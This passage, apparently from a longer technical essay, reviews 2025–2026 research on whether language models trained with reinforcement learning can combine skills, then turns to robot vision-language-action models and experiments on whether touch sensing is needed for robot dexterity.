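The model that practised pairs also solved about 15 percent of problems with four functions, up from 1 percent before training. The model that practised single functions got about 90 percent of single-function problems right but still could not combine the functions. On problems with five functions, the advantage of training on combinations grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts.

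Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kind of mistakes made. On three-function problems, more than half of the other models' responses ignored the composition, for example by working out one function and stopping. After the training on pairs, that mistake disappeared, and most failures came from getting an individual function wrong. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) similarly found that when models learn from examples in a prompt, success depends heavily on recognising that the task is a composition and matching each skill to the right step.

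Yuan and colleagues found that practice at composing string functions also helped a model with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew basic Countdown arithmetic solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles before the string practice and 35 percent after it, with no further practice at Countdown. The string practice did not help a model that lacked the basic arithmetic.

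This is good evidence that a model can learn to combine skills and then use that ability on skills it never practised combining, but weaker evidence that it could do so reliably. The model solved 64 percent of two-function problems, as expected if it got each function right 80 percent of the time. At that rate it should also have solved 51 percent of three-function problems and 41 percent of four-function problems, but it solved only 27 and 15 percent. The strings often get longer at each step, which may explain part of the shortfall.

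### An experiment that found no gain

An earlier test suggested that practising skills separately is not enough for models to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill but mostly failed on problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues could explain this by the training, which never rewarded the models for combining skills.

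That explanation doesn't cover the experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), which used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results starting again from 0 after 10. Arbitrary labels replaced the numbers so that a model could not rely on ordinary sums. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to the starting number gives 3, working backwards gives 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = −1, which counts as 10.

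In the main experiment, some models had learned to reason only forwards, some only backwards, and some both ways. Reinforcement learning on harder problems raised the scores of the models with both methods from 47 to about 96 percent, mostly because they learned which method suited which problem. The forward-only models reached 58 percent and the backward-only models 51 percent, and none of them developed the method it lacked.

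Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. When the models' earlier training had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five greatly improved their performance on those longer chains. The same reinforcement learning gave no improvement when the earlier training had included only separate problems, although the models had the individual skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

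The two experiments differ in more than their subject:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights |
| Earlier training | About 116,000 solutions, seen twice | 2,048 solutions, seen 20 times |
| Combinations in reinforcement learning | Two functions | Three to five parts, each with one or two steps |
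| Problems available | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for moving away from the earlier model | None | Yes |

The length of the first combinations could account for the difference, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a skill that never earns a reward. Suppose a model joins two parts correctly 10 percent of the time, by luck or a half-learned habit. In 16 attempts at a pair, it has about an 81 percent chance of at least one success to learn from. A chain of three parts has two joins, so the model gets it right 1 percent of the time and has only about an 8 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. With five parts, it almost never succeeds.

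An experimenter could test this by starting reinforcement learning on chains of two with the models that had seen no chains. If the models then improved on longer chains, they had needed an easier starting point rather than worked examples of composition.

The models' training before the two experiments may also matter. The names of the string functions were new, but the notation f(g(x)) is common in computer code, so a model trained on a lot of code would have encountered it many times. Yuan's model may therefore have learned something about nesting before the experiment began. The arithmetic chains, by contrast, used an unusual format, and 20 passes through a small set of separate problems may have ingrained the model's habit of solving one problem and stopping.

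Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe support this second explanation in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of symbol substitutions, so they knew all its training data and could check each step it wrote. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to compress several steps into one valid step, which it reused in other problems. It also solved problems that it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even with far more attempts. But the compressed steps emerged only if the earlier training had organised the single steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten.

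Both original results could then be right. Reinforcement learning can produce a new combination of skills when earlier training supplies something to build on, which can be less than a worked example of that combination.

### Longer problems and new shapes

A chain of four functions is longer than a chain of two but has the same shape. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about rearranging familiar parts, which need not make the whole longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the arithmetic game Countdown to separate the ability to handle longer combinations from the ability to handle new arrangements.

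Every solution to the puzzle has a shape. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, a player can use:

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 8 ÷ ⅓ = 24

Park and colleagues write this shape as A/(B − C/D), whatever the numbers are. They removed one family of shapes from the training puzzles, all those built on A/B + C. The original model sometimes wrote expressions of that kind, but very rarely for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. After reinforcement learning on the other shapes, the model used the removed ones correctly, first the three-number shape and then the four-number shapes that contain it.

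The models also solved some puzzles longer than those they were trained on. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, the smallest model solved 68 percent of five-number puzzles and 41 percent of six-number puzzles when given 32 attempts at each.

Some shapes stayed harder than others of the same length. When the last operation was a division, the smallest model answered correctly 88 percent of the time if there were two numbers on each side of the division sign, 77 percent if there were three before it, and only 61 percent if there were three after it. The solution for 24 has three numbers after the sign, so a model that writes from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out that the rest equals a third. When the three numbers come first, the model can work out their value before it writes the division sign. The largest model, with 7 billion weights, narrowed the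 gap to 83 against 80 percent.

So a model can combine known operations in a structure it was not trained on, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. But its success depends on where the hard part falls, whereas a person who can think that John loves Mary can just as easily think that Mary loves John.

### Practising the parts or the whole

Training a model on short tasks and letting it combine them into long ones would be cheaper than training it on long tasks. Turing's inference from the ear and the eye had the same attraction. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of training directly.

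One of their tasks was to edit a list. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might ask it to delete the item at position 0 of that list, giving [2, 4, 3], and then insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained some models only on single-step problems and others only on combined problems, for the same number of training steps.

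Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but did little for combined problems, while training on combined problems improved both. The difference was larger when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting, and largest when it had to work out several branches separately and merge the results. On these branching tasks, all the models were nearly perfect at the single steps, but those trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as it grew. The same pattern appeared in a small trial where models had to call several software tools to fulfil a request.

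He and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let ε be the model's error rate on the single steps it practised. Its chance of failing a combined task is then at most:

C × ε

C measures how well the practice covered the situations that arise in the combined task. If a task has 30 steps and the practice problems match its situations perfectly, C is 30, and a model with an error rate of 1 percent fails at most 30 percent of the time. But if one kind of situation is five times as common in the combined task as it was in practice, C rises to 150 and the limit becomes 150 percent, which is higher than any possible failure rate. When branches have to merge, some situations never occur in single-step practice, so even perfect accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the combined task.

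If a mistake in the first step always ruins the answer, a model that fails 5 percent of combined tasks gets the first step wrong in at most 5 percent of them.

These results provide quantitative evidence on the premise missing from Turing's inference. Training on combinations gave only modest improvements on tasks that needed a skill the models had not learned.

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found an easy way to combine ordinary mathematics exercises into new problems. One exercise asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The solutions are 5 and 2, so the sum is 7. They call this sum X, replace a 1 in a second exercise with Y, and add a sentence saying that Y is 6 less than X. A model then has to solve the first exercise before it can solve the second.

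The researchers joined exercises in pairs because a model learns nothing more from exercises it always solves. A model with 4 billion weights, trained on 12,000 exercises, soon solved about three-quarters of them at every attempt. Joining two easy exercises makes a harder one. After training on pairs, the same model's accuracy on chains of three exercises was 69.39 percent, compared with 40.27 percent for a model trained on the original exercises. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights also improved, by 10 to 27 percentage points.

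The rise from 40 to 69 percent could reflect a smaller improvement on each exercise rather than a new ability, because errors accumulate along a chain. If the three exercises in a chain succeed or fail independently, it corresponds to a rise from 74 to 89 percent on each. Some of that could come from the models getting used to sentences about X and Y, but not all of it, because the models trained on pairs also did better on ordinary tests without such sentences, though by less. For the smallest model, the average over six tests rose from 28.1 to 31.4 percent.

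Two further comparisons suggest that the benefit came from having to find a result and then use it. Training on 12,000 connected pairs gave an average of 30.3 percent. When Xu and colleagues put the same exercises next to each other without connecting them, the average was 24.8 percent, lower than with no pairs. When they connected the exercises but gave the model the value of X, it was 28.0 percent. Training only on chains of three gave 29.8 percent, no better than pairs. Starting with single exercises and moving on to pairs and then threes worked best, at 36.4 percent.

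### A program around the model

In the work described so far, the model had to do the combining itself, in one growing stretch of text. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, moved much of that work to a *harness*, the software that controls what a model reads and runs the commands it writes. In their preferred version, a long document stays in the computer's memory. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers.

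Each copy handles only a short problem of a familiar kind, however long the document is. If a model has learned to label the questions in a 32,000-token file piece by piece, the same program works on a file eight times as long by running the loop more times. After training only on short tasks, models with this harness could handle tasks 2 to 64 times as long, while the same network reading everything at once improved much less.

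This didn't always carry over to harder tasks. Training a stronger model on the short tasks raised its average on eight difficult tests only from 46.1 to 48.5 percent. Zhang and his co-authors got the average to 58.5 percent by training the model on practice tasks designed by a more capable model. That model had studied examples from the same families as the tests and had supplied a suitable way of dividing up the work. So the larger improvement depended on a person or model already knowing a good way to divide it.

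They also tested composition by taking 87 problems that the trained model solved 97.5 percent of the time and arranging them in sequences of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next problem. If joining the problems made them no harder, the model should have completed about 90 percent of the sequences (0.975⁴), or more, since it had two tries at each problem. It completed 55.2 percent. Advising it to pass the remaining problems to a fresh copy of itself lowered the figure to 47.2 percent. After further training in how to do that, it completed 77.5 percent.

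Combining the four problems therefore lowered the score by at least 35 points, and training on the combined problems recovered about 22 of them. The program around the model also has the explicit structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind needed, with variables that can hold any content and steps that apply regardless of that content. They had allowed that a network could be part of such a system, but they would have been less comfortable with the network learning to write the program.

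### From a picture to a sentence

Combining skills is even harder when one works on pictures and the other on words. Suppose a model has to read the sizes of several shapes from a diagram and then solve a problem about their areas. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time when tested separately, it should succeed on about 81 percent of the complete tasks. A score of 60 percent would mean that it loses 21 percentage points when it has to combine the two steps.

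In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025), Tianle Li, Jihai Zhang and colleagues found that models that did well on separate skills after training did worse when a task combined those skills. Models trained on written problems also did worse when the problems were shown as pictures. Reinforcement learning left smaller gaps than training models to copy worked solutions, but did not close them.

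Making the model describe the picture in words before reasoning about it helped considerably, especially when the training also rewarded accurate descriptions. Step-by-step output helps in the same way in the example of Ann's mother. The description turns what the model sees into text, which it has had far more practice reasoning with. The improvement also suggests that the model often had the information, but not in a form that the next step could use, as with the two descriptions of sound that IBM's speech researchers compared.

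### Robots with a slow planner and a fast controller

A robot that follows spoken or written requests must connect language and vision to movement. Since 2023 many laboratories have used *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. They usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control.

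Large models are slow, but a hand losing its grip on a cup may have only a few hundredths of a second to respond. Several designs therefore divide the work between a large, slow model and a smaller, faster one. Helix, which the robot company Figure announced in February 2025, has a planner with 7 billion weights that processes the camera images and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. The planner sends a controller with 80 million weights a list of numbers that summarises what to do. The controller also receives the camera images, and it adjusts the robot's arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second.

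The robot makes 8 plans a second, and the controller makes 25 adjustments for each one. If someone nudges the cup, the controller can follow it using the latest image, without a new plan. An instruction such as "not that one, the blue one" does require a new plan, but the robot can wait an eighth of a second for it. Nvidia's GR00T N1, which followed a month later, divides planning and control in a similar way.

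Helix resembles the systems, common by the 1990s, that combined a reasoning program with fast reflexes. The main difference is that engineers used to decide what messages the planner could send, whereas Helix learned both parts together, so training shaped the list of numbers that passes between them. This avoids designing the connection by hand but makes it harder to find out what went wrong when the robot picks up the wrong cup.

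π0.5 (April 2025), a robot model from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, uses words as an intermediate step between an instruction and movement. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a smaller task such as "pick up the pillow", then produces about a second of movement to carry it out. When the company tested it in homes outside the training data, it could put away dishes and make beds, though not every time. In the company's tests, performance in a new home improved as the number of homes in the training data rose to about 100, where it came close to that of a model trained in the test home itself.

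We would expect this result if the problem were a shortage of varied data, and it is encouraging for the construction claim. But the company chose the homes and the tasks. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested π0, an earlier model from the same company, on their own robot arm in more than 300 trials, with objects and scenes they chose. On average, the robot got about 42 percent of the way through a task. It often moved sensibly towards objects it had not met before, but it sometimes froze partway, and its success could depend on how the researchers worded the request.

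Simulations allow a stricter test because researchers can change one thing at a time. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, several models had reached success rates above 90 percent. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) made modest changes to the same tasks and found that success could fall from 95 percent to below 30 percent when the camera or the robot started in a different position. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and some of the same models' success rates fell to zero. These models still reached for the target object's usual place after the object was gone, and made the usual movement when the instruction was nonsense.

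Those models had linked language to movement less well than their scores suggested. Each familiar scene had only one task, so a model could learn the movement from the picture and ignore the words. The tests covered models from 2025, and newer ones may do better with more varied training. A fair test of any model keeps the scene the same and changes only the request. With a cup and a bowl on the table, a robot that can put the cup in the bowl should also be able to put the bowl over the cup. Even a robot that understood both requests perfectly would sometimes fail, because a camera often can't show whether the cup is slipping. Touch sensors can help detect this.

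## Touch, and the dispute over what dexterity needs, 1979–2026

A person holding a cup can feel how hard her fingers are pressing and whether the cup has begun to slide, because touch receptors in her skin supply this information. In 1979 the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated that the smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light contact, as Brooks recounts in his 2025 essay on humanoid robots. About 1,000 of them are at the tip of each finger, and they are much sparser elsewhere.

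### Four kinds of receptor

Some of these receptors fire for as long as pressure lasts, while others fire only when it changes. Some respond to contact on a small patch of skin and others to contact over a much larger area. Together, these two distinctions give four types, which anatomists associate with four kinds of nerve ending.

| Nerve ending | Under steady pressure | Area covered | Mainly responds to |
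|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | Keeps firing | Small | Gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture |
| Meissner | Falls silent | Small | The faint vibration of a slight slip |
| Ruffini | Keeps firing | Large | Stretching of the skin |
| Pacinian | Falls silent | Large | Fast vibration, even from a distance |

When someone picks up an egg, the Meissner and Pacinian endings fire as her fingers make contact, and the Merkel endings keep firing while she holds it. If the shell starts to slide, the Meissner endings fire again, even though the total force may hardly have changed. Sensors in her muscles and tendons also measure stretch and tension, so she can judge roughly how hard she is pulling even without feeling in her skin.

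The reflex that tightens the hand's grip after a small slip takes about 70 milliseconds. People also set their grip in advance by guessing from an object's appearance what it is made of and how heavy it will be, and they quickly correct the force if they guessed wrong. In 2000 Randall Flanagan and Michael Beltzner found that correcting the force doesn't necessarily change how heavy the object feels. When volunteers repeatedly lifted a small cube and a large one of the same weight, they soon applied the right force to both, but the small cube still felt heavier.

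Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. She tried again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She could still see the matches and feel forces through the rest of her hand, but she failed several times to get a match out of the box and could not pick up one that had fallen on the table. When she finally had one, she fumbled to turn it the right way round. Lighting it took her four times as long as before.

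This ablation on a person suggests that fingertip touch makes the task much faster, though she managed without it. She had handled small objects with normal fingertip touch all her life, so the film can't show whether anyone could learn the skill without it.

### A hand that solved a cube without touch

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube without any sense of touch. An ordinary program computed which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the hand. The network was the robot's *policy*, the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, three cameras tracked the cube, and sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

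The hand could also have had touch sensors. A year earlier, after a similar hand learned to turn a block, OpenAI had explained that a few sensors it could simulate well had worked better than many it could not. Good simulation mattered because the policy practised only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The training program kept changing the size of the cube, the friction and many other properties, over a wider range as the policy improved, so that the real hand and cube amounted to one more variation.

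In ten trials, the real hand succeeded 60 percent of the time on scrambles that take 15 turns to undo and 20 percent of the time on the hardest ones, which take 26. If the turns succeed or fail independently, a 20 percent success rate over 26 turns means each turn succeeds about 94 percent of the time.

Practice and external instruments had made up for the missing sense of touch. But the instruments supplied the policy with the cube's position and the rotation of its faces, and a person feeling for a match in a box has no such information. The extensive practice also produced skill with only one object.

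### Brooks's case against learning from video

By September 2025, when Brooks published his essay, companies that build humanoid robots planned to train them largely on recordings of people at work. Tesla's workers folded T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks that carried five cameras. Figure argued that because its robots see and move much as people do, it could "transfer knowledge directly from everyday human video". Brooks thought it fantasy that such robots would match people at manual work within decades. His argument runs roughly as follows:

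1. Learning systems mastered speech, images and text with the help of front ends that people had engineered.
2. Those front ends built on technologies for recording speech, pictures and language and presenting them to people elsewhere.
3. No such technology exists for touch.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So robots that learn only from video of human hands will not become dexterous.

Brooks is open about his stake in this dispute, though readers can still check his premises. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it bothers when, in their view, humanoids are about to take over.

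The first premise is weakest for text. Brooks counts tokens (about 50,000 kinds for English) and the lists of numbers that represent them (12,288 numbers per token in GPT-3) as a front end. But people only chose to use tokens and set the length of the lists, and programs learned most of the rest from text. The speech network wav2vec 2.0 and the vision transformer also learned much of what engineers had once designed by hand. So the premise holds in a milder form, that some engineering of the input helps, especially when data are scarce.

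His remarks on the telephone are more useful. Engineers compressed speech so that more calls could share a wire, and they knew they had kept enough of the signal if the listener could understand it. Touch has no such check, but an experimenter could create one by having someone try to light a match with a remote robot hand while feeling only what its sensors measured. If she did it about as quickly as with her own hand, the signal would contain everything the task needs. If she failed, the sensors might be inadequate or the hand might be too clumsy.

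A group led by Pulkit Agrawal at MIT has built something close to this. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to her own, about 10 centimetres away. Her fingers drive the robot's fingers, and she feels the forces on the robot's finger joints while touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. She does not feel what those sensors measure, so the device is better for collecting data than for testing the signal.

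Brooks's argument combines two shortages, and fixing one would not fix the other. If video lacks information that dexterity requires, robots need touch sensors and recordings made with them. They need a front end for touch if learning systems can't make sense of touch signals.

Brooks also doubts that researchers are training robots to learn the right thing. A typical policy maps the latest sensor readings directly to the next action. He suspects that someone lighting a match follows a plan (take a match, turn it round, strike it) and uses touch to adjust how she carries out each step. If so, robots would have to learn both the plans and the adjustments. He suggests that such plans might be represented by finite state machines, which he had used to build his walking robot Genghis. This part of his essay comes closest to describing a missing principle, because he does not know how a robot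 could learn such a thing.

### Touch in place of a camera

If robots mainly lack sensors, adding touch should help most where cameras can't see the contact. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, using a real arm with a two-fingered gripper. A pad on each finger measured pressure at 512 points. For each of three tasks, they trained four versions of a policy on the same 200 or so successful demonstrations: one with touch, one with a wrist camera, one with both and one with neither. All four versions also used two other cameras. They ran 60 trials of each version on each task.

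| Task | Neither | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Insert a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

The robot did better with touch than with the wrist camera on all three tasks, although the difference on the plug task could be due to chance. Adding the wrist camera to touch did not consistently help. When the robot only had to place a rigid block in a box, in plain view, it succeeded in 15 of 25 trials with touch and 15 of 25 without it.

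This is strong evidence that missing sensors limited the robot's performance. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain the differences, since all four versions had the same demonstrations. In the whiteboard trials without a wrist camera, touch helped the robot both pick up the eraser and finish the job. It picked up the eraser in 48 of 60 trials with touch and 23 of 60 without. Once it had the eraser, it finished the job in 43 of 48 trials with touch and 13 of 23 without.

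The experiment gives less support to the idea of a missing front end. The policy received each pad's readings as a small grey image, which it processed with the same network as the camera images. That network had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs and was not designed for touch. The policy also used far fewer readings than the pads supplied, probably too few to capture the quick vibrations of a slip. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from information that changes more slowly, such as whether the fingers were holding anything and where. These results come from one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per version.

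### Borrowing a front end from vision

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTouch*, measured how much a specialised front end adds. They started from π0.5, the robot model that tidied bedrooms using cameras alone, and gave it a common type of touch sensor, in which a small camera films a soft gel pad from behind as objects press into it. The front end was an *encoder*, a network that turns each picture of the gel into lists of numbers. The success rates below are averages over four simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each and only 50 demonstrations to learn from.

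| What the policy received from touch | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% |
| A single summary from an encoder trained on touch | 57.5% |
| Output of an encoder trained on ordinary images | 67.8% |
| Full output of the touch encoder, which kept learning during the task | 70.5% |
| Full output of the touch encoder, left unchanged | 74.3% |

An encoder made for ordinary images provided 29 of the 35 percentage points that touch could add. The specialised encoder helped most with inserting a tube, where it raised the success rate from 73 to 100 percent. Training it further with only 50 demonstrations made results worse overall.

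So a front end for touch is useful, and one already exists. It is a network that learned from recordings of touch, so nobody had to understand touch the way telephone engineers understood speech. The gel pad also helps because it turns pressure into an image, to which researchers can apply decades of work on vision. Brooks could fairly count the pad as an engineered front end, which would support his view that front ends matter but weaken his claim that touch has none.

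The system in Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), *τ*, borrows even more from vision. Its touch encoder begins as a copy of π0.5's image encoder. During training, it also learns to use the current touch readings and the robot's next movements to predict how the camera's view will change. The system was tested in 20 real trials at each of four tasks (inserting a plug, inserting a USB connector, pressing a stamp and erasing a whiteboard). One version succeeded 71.25 percent of the time on average, compared with 31.25 percent for the best rival.

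That rival also used touch, so having the sensors can't explain the gap. The other systems usually grasped the object and often made contact in the right place, but then failed at the end. One lined up the plug in 85 percent of its trials but never pushed it fully in.

### Recordings of human touch

Brooks wrote that people have no technology for capturing and storing touch. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, built a modest version. A person wears a glove that measures pressure at four places on each fingertip, giving 20 readings in all, while a linkage on the back of the hand measures the finger joints and a camera films from the wrist. The robot has a five-fingered hand with 22 joints, and software reduces its much more detailed touch readings to the same 20-number format.

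The five tasks were to turn one page of a book, screw in a light bulb, flip a circuit breaker, sort similar-looking balls by material, and move water with a dropper. For each task, the researchers collected 150 demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely and 1,000 from people wearing the glove. The model learned to predict the next movements and the touch readings they would produce. Over ten real trials per task, it scored 70 percent, while a version that used vision alone scored 26 percent. A version that received touch readings but never learned to predict them scored 42 percent.

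These scores include partial credit. Turning several pages at once earns 0.7, so a robot that did this every time would score 70 percent without ever turning just one page, as asked. Each task also had only ten trials.

On the page, the bulb and the switch, the researchers varied the number of human demonstrations:

| Human demonstrations per task | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 250 | 8% |
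| 500 | 29% |
| 750 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 84% |

The score was still rising steeply at 1,000 human demonstrations, as one would expect if data were the main shortage. But each demonstration added video and hand movements as well as touch, so the rise alone doesn't show that touch was responsible. A better comparison is the vision-only version, which averaged 32 percent on the same three tasks with all 1,000 demonstrations, about what the full model achieved with half as many.

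A model trained only on human recordings scored zero because human movements are not commands that the robot can carry out. More sensing could also hurt performance. When the researchers gave the model the positions of the robot's own joints, its score fell from 70 to 18 percent because it used them to replay nearly the same movement each time and responded less to vision and touch.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that these tasks require a missing principle, since more of the right data brought large gains. It doesn't show how far the gains would continue, or whether they would extend to a task that nobody had performed while wearing the glove.

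### Learning from touch, then doing without it

The woman with numb fingertips had learned to handle matches while she could still feel them. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with a robot, using a policy with touch sensors as the teacher and a policy with only cameras as the student.

A policy of this type begins with a random movement and refines it in ten steps. During training, the student stops at a randomly chosen step, and the teacher computes its own refinement of the same movement using touch. The program then adjusts the student so that its refinement, and the activity inside its network, come closer to the teacher's. The student is also trained on human-chosen or scripted demonstrations in the usual way. After training, the teacher and its touch sensors are no longer needed.

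On four simulated tasks with about 100 attempts each, the student succeeded 77.5 percent of the time, the teacher 79.5 percent and an ordinary vision-only policy 61.5 percent. On a real robot, with 20 trials per task, the student succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, the teacher 76.25 percent and the ordinary policy 50 percent.

To check how much of the improvement came from simply having a teacher, the researchers also used a teacher without touch, which raised the simulated average to 66.0 percent. A teacher with touch raised it to 74.5 percent with the same training, so touch accounted for the larger share of the improvement.

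The student had the same cameras as the ordinary policy, so the images must have contained signs of contact that ordinary training had not taught the policy to use. For these tasks, part of the policy's shortfall therefore came from its training. This is encouraging for people who want robots to work with cameras alone, but it is not evidence that video alone is enough, because training the teacher still required recordings of touch.

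The method also failed on some tasks. In a simulated task of inserting an object into a hole, touch raised the teacher's success rate to 85 percent, while the student stayed at 25 percent, the same as the ordinary policy. When the robot had to classify objects by grasping them, the teacher scored 99 percent and the student 51. Yang, Wang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the cameras lacked the information or the training failed to extract it.

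For the hole, the training may explain the result. In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of simulated tasks, but they trained a vision-only policy on six tasks together and allowed each attempt twice the usual time. This policy inserted the object in 88 percent of attempts. It lifted a can in only 25 percent, compared with 59 percent for the vision-only policy in the teacher experiment. How much a task seems to need touch can therefore depend heavily on how researchers train and test the vision-only policy.

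### Switching touch off

A robot can have touch sensors and hardly use them. Li, Lou and colleagues tested for this by replacing a policy's touch readings with a fixed picture of a finger touching nothing. They tested their own policy, SimpleTouch, alongside FTP-1, which had been trained on a large collection of touch recordings. Each policy made 100 simulated attempts per task in each condition.

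| Policy | Lift a can | Same, touch off | Lift a bottle | Same, touch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacInno | 88% | 0% | 78% | 8% |
| FTP-1 | 94% | 80% | 61% | 77% |
| SimpleTouch | 65% | 55% | 82% | 70% |

TacInno depended almost entirely on touch, while FTP-1 lifted the bottle more often without it. An ablation measures what one system relies on, and another system may do the same job differently. FTP-1 managed 80 percent with touch switched off, so TacInno's fall from 88 percent to zero does not mean that lifting a can requires touch. The fixed picture was also misleading in a way that numbness is not, as if the woman's fingertips had felt only air while she was holding the match.

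Li, Lou and colleagues think many policies neglect touch because most of it is predictable. When a gripper closes on a can, the gel dents, and a policy that knows the fingers are closing and can see the can has little to learn from the dent. In their tests, the images and the robot's own positions and movements supplied 97 percent of the information they could extract about how the touch readings would change. So they trained their policy to anticipate only the remainder:

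tactile innovation = actual change in touch − change expected from the current touch, the images and the movements

Suppose closing the fingers slightly should raise a pressure reading by 3 units but raises it by only 2. The innovation, which is the difference between the actual and expected change, is −1, and it may be the first sign that the can is tipping. A separate network compresses this difference into 16 bits for each moment of the demonstrations, and the policy learns to predict those bits while it learns to move.

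On four real tasks, with 50 trials each, the policy succeeded 70.5 percent of the time. Without the training on innovation, it succeeded 47.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 51.5 percent of a version with no touch input. Adding sensors alone brought no benefit here, because the policy also had to learn which part of the signal was informative, which is the kind of work a front end does.

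Of these results, this is the best candidate for a principle that robots had lacked, but Li, Lou and colleagues took the idea from estimation theory. Engineers in that field in the 1960s used "innovation" to mean the difference between a measurement and its predicted value. Like convolution, the idea had been in print for decades before anyone applied it here.

### The replies, and robot hands in late 2026

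Companies that rely on cameras and large amounts of data have answered the sceptics mainly with demonstrations. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, had proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. He complained that robots trained by remote control had no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers, and a precision of only about 1 to 3 centimetres. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, tried some of his tasks using cameras and simple grippers without touch sensors. Its robots washed a greasy frying pan and used a key, though not every time.

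Such demonstrations show that vision can do more than a reader of Brooks's essay might expect. They are weaker evidence of general dexterity, because the company trained its model further on examples of each task.

In October 2025, two weeks after Brooks's essay appeared, Figure announced a robot with a camera in each palm and fingertip touch sensors that it said could detect a weight of 3 grams. Brooks had allowed that companies might be concealing what they were really doing.

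The experiments of 2026 don't refute the bet on scale, since none of them trained on nearly as much video as Figure and Tesla intend to use. The vision-only model that averaged 32 percent was trained on 1,000 human demonstrations per task. An experimenter could train it on 10,000 and see whether it matched the model that used touch. If it did, touch would have reduced the data needed without being essential. If it levelled off well below, the video probably lacked information the tasks required.

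Robot hands are still limited. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, and that two parallel fingers remained the standard robot hand. Most of the experiments here used such grippers. The five-fingered hand came from Sharpa Robotics, one of the institutions behind the study that used it. Touch sensors also have problems, including maintenance, and Yang, Tangri and colleagues found that readings shifted when they replaced one of their cheap pads.

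Inserting small connectors is a good test of these robots' current limits. Yang, Shi and colleagues' robot inserted a USB connector in 30 percent of real trials with touch and 10 percent without. In simulation, Yang, Wang and colleagues' robot inserted an HDMI plug only 3 or 4 percent of the time, with or without touch. Cheng and colleagues' robot, trained on 100 demonstrations per task, did better. It succeeded 71.25 percent of the time on average over four tasks, so it must have averaged at least 42.5 percent on the plug and the USB connector, even if it never failed at the other two. The extra demonstrations may not be the reason, since the equipment was also different.

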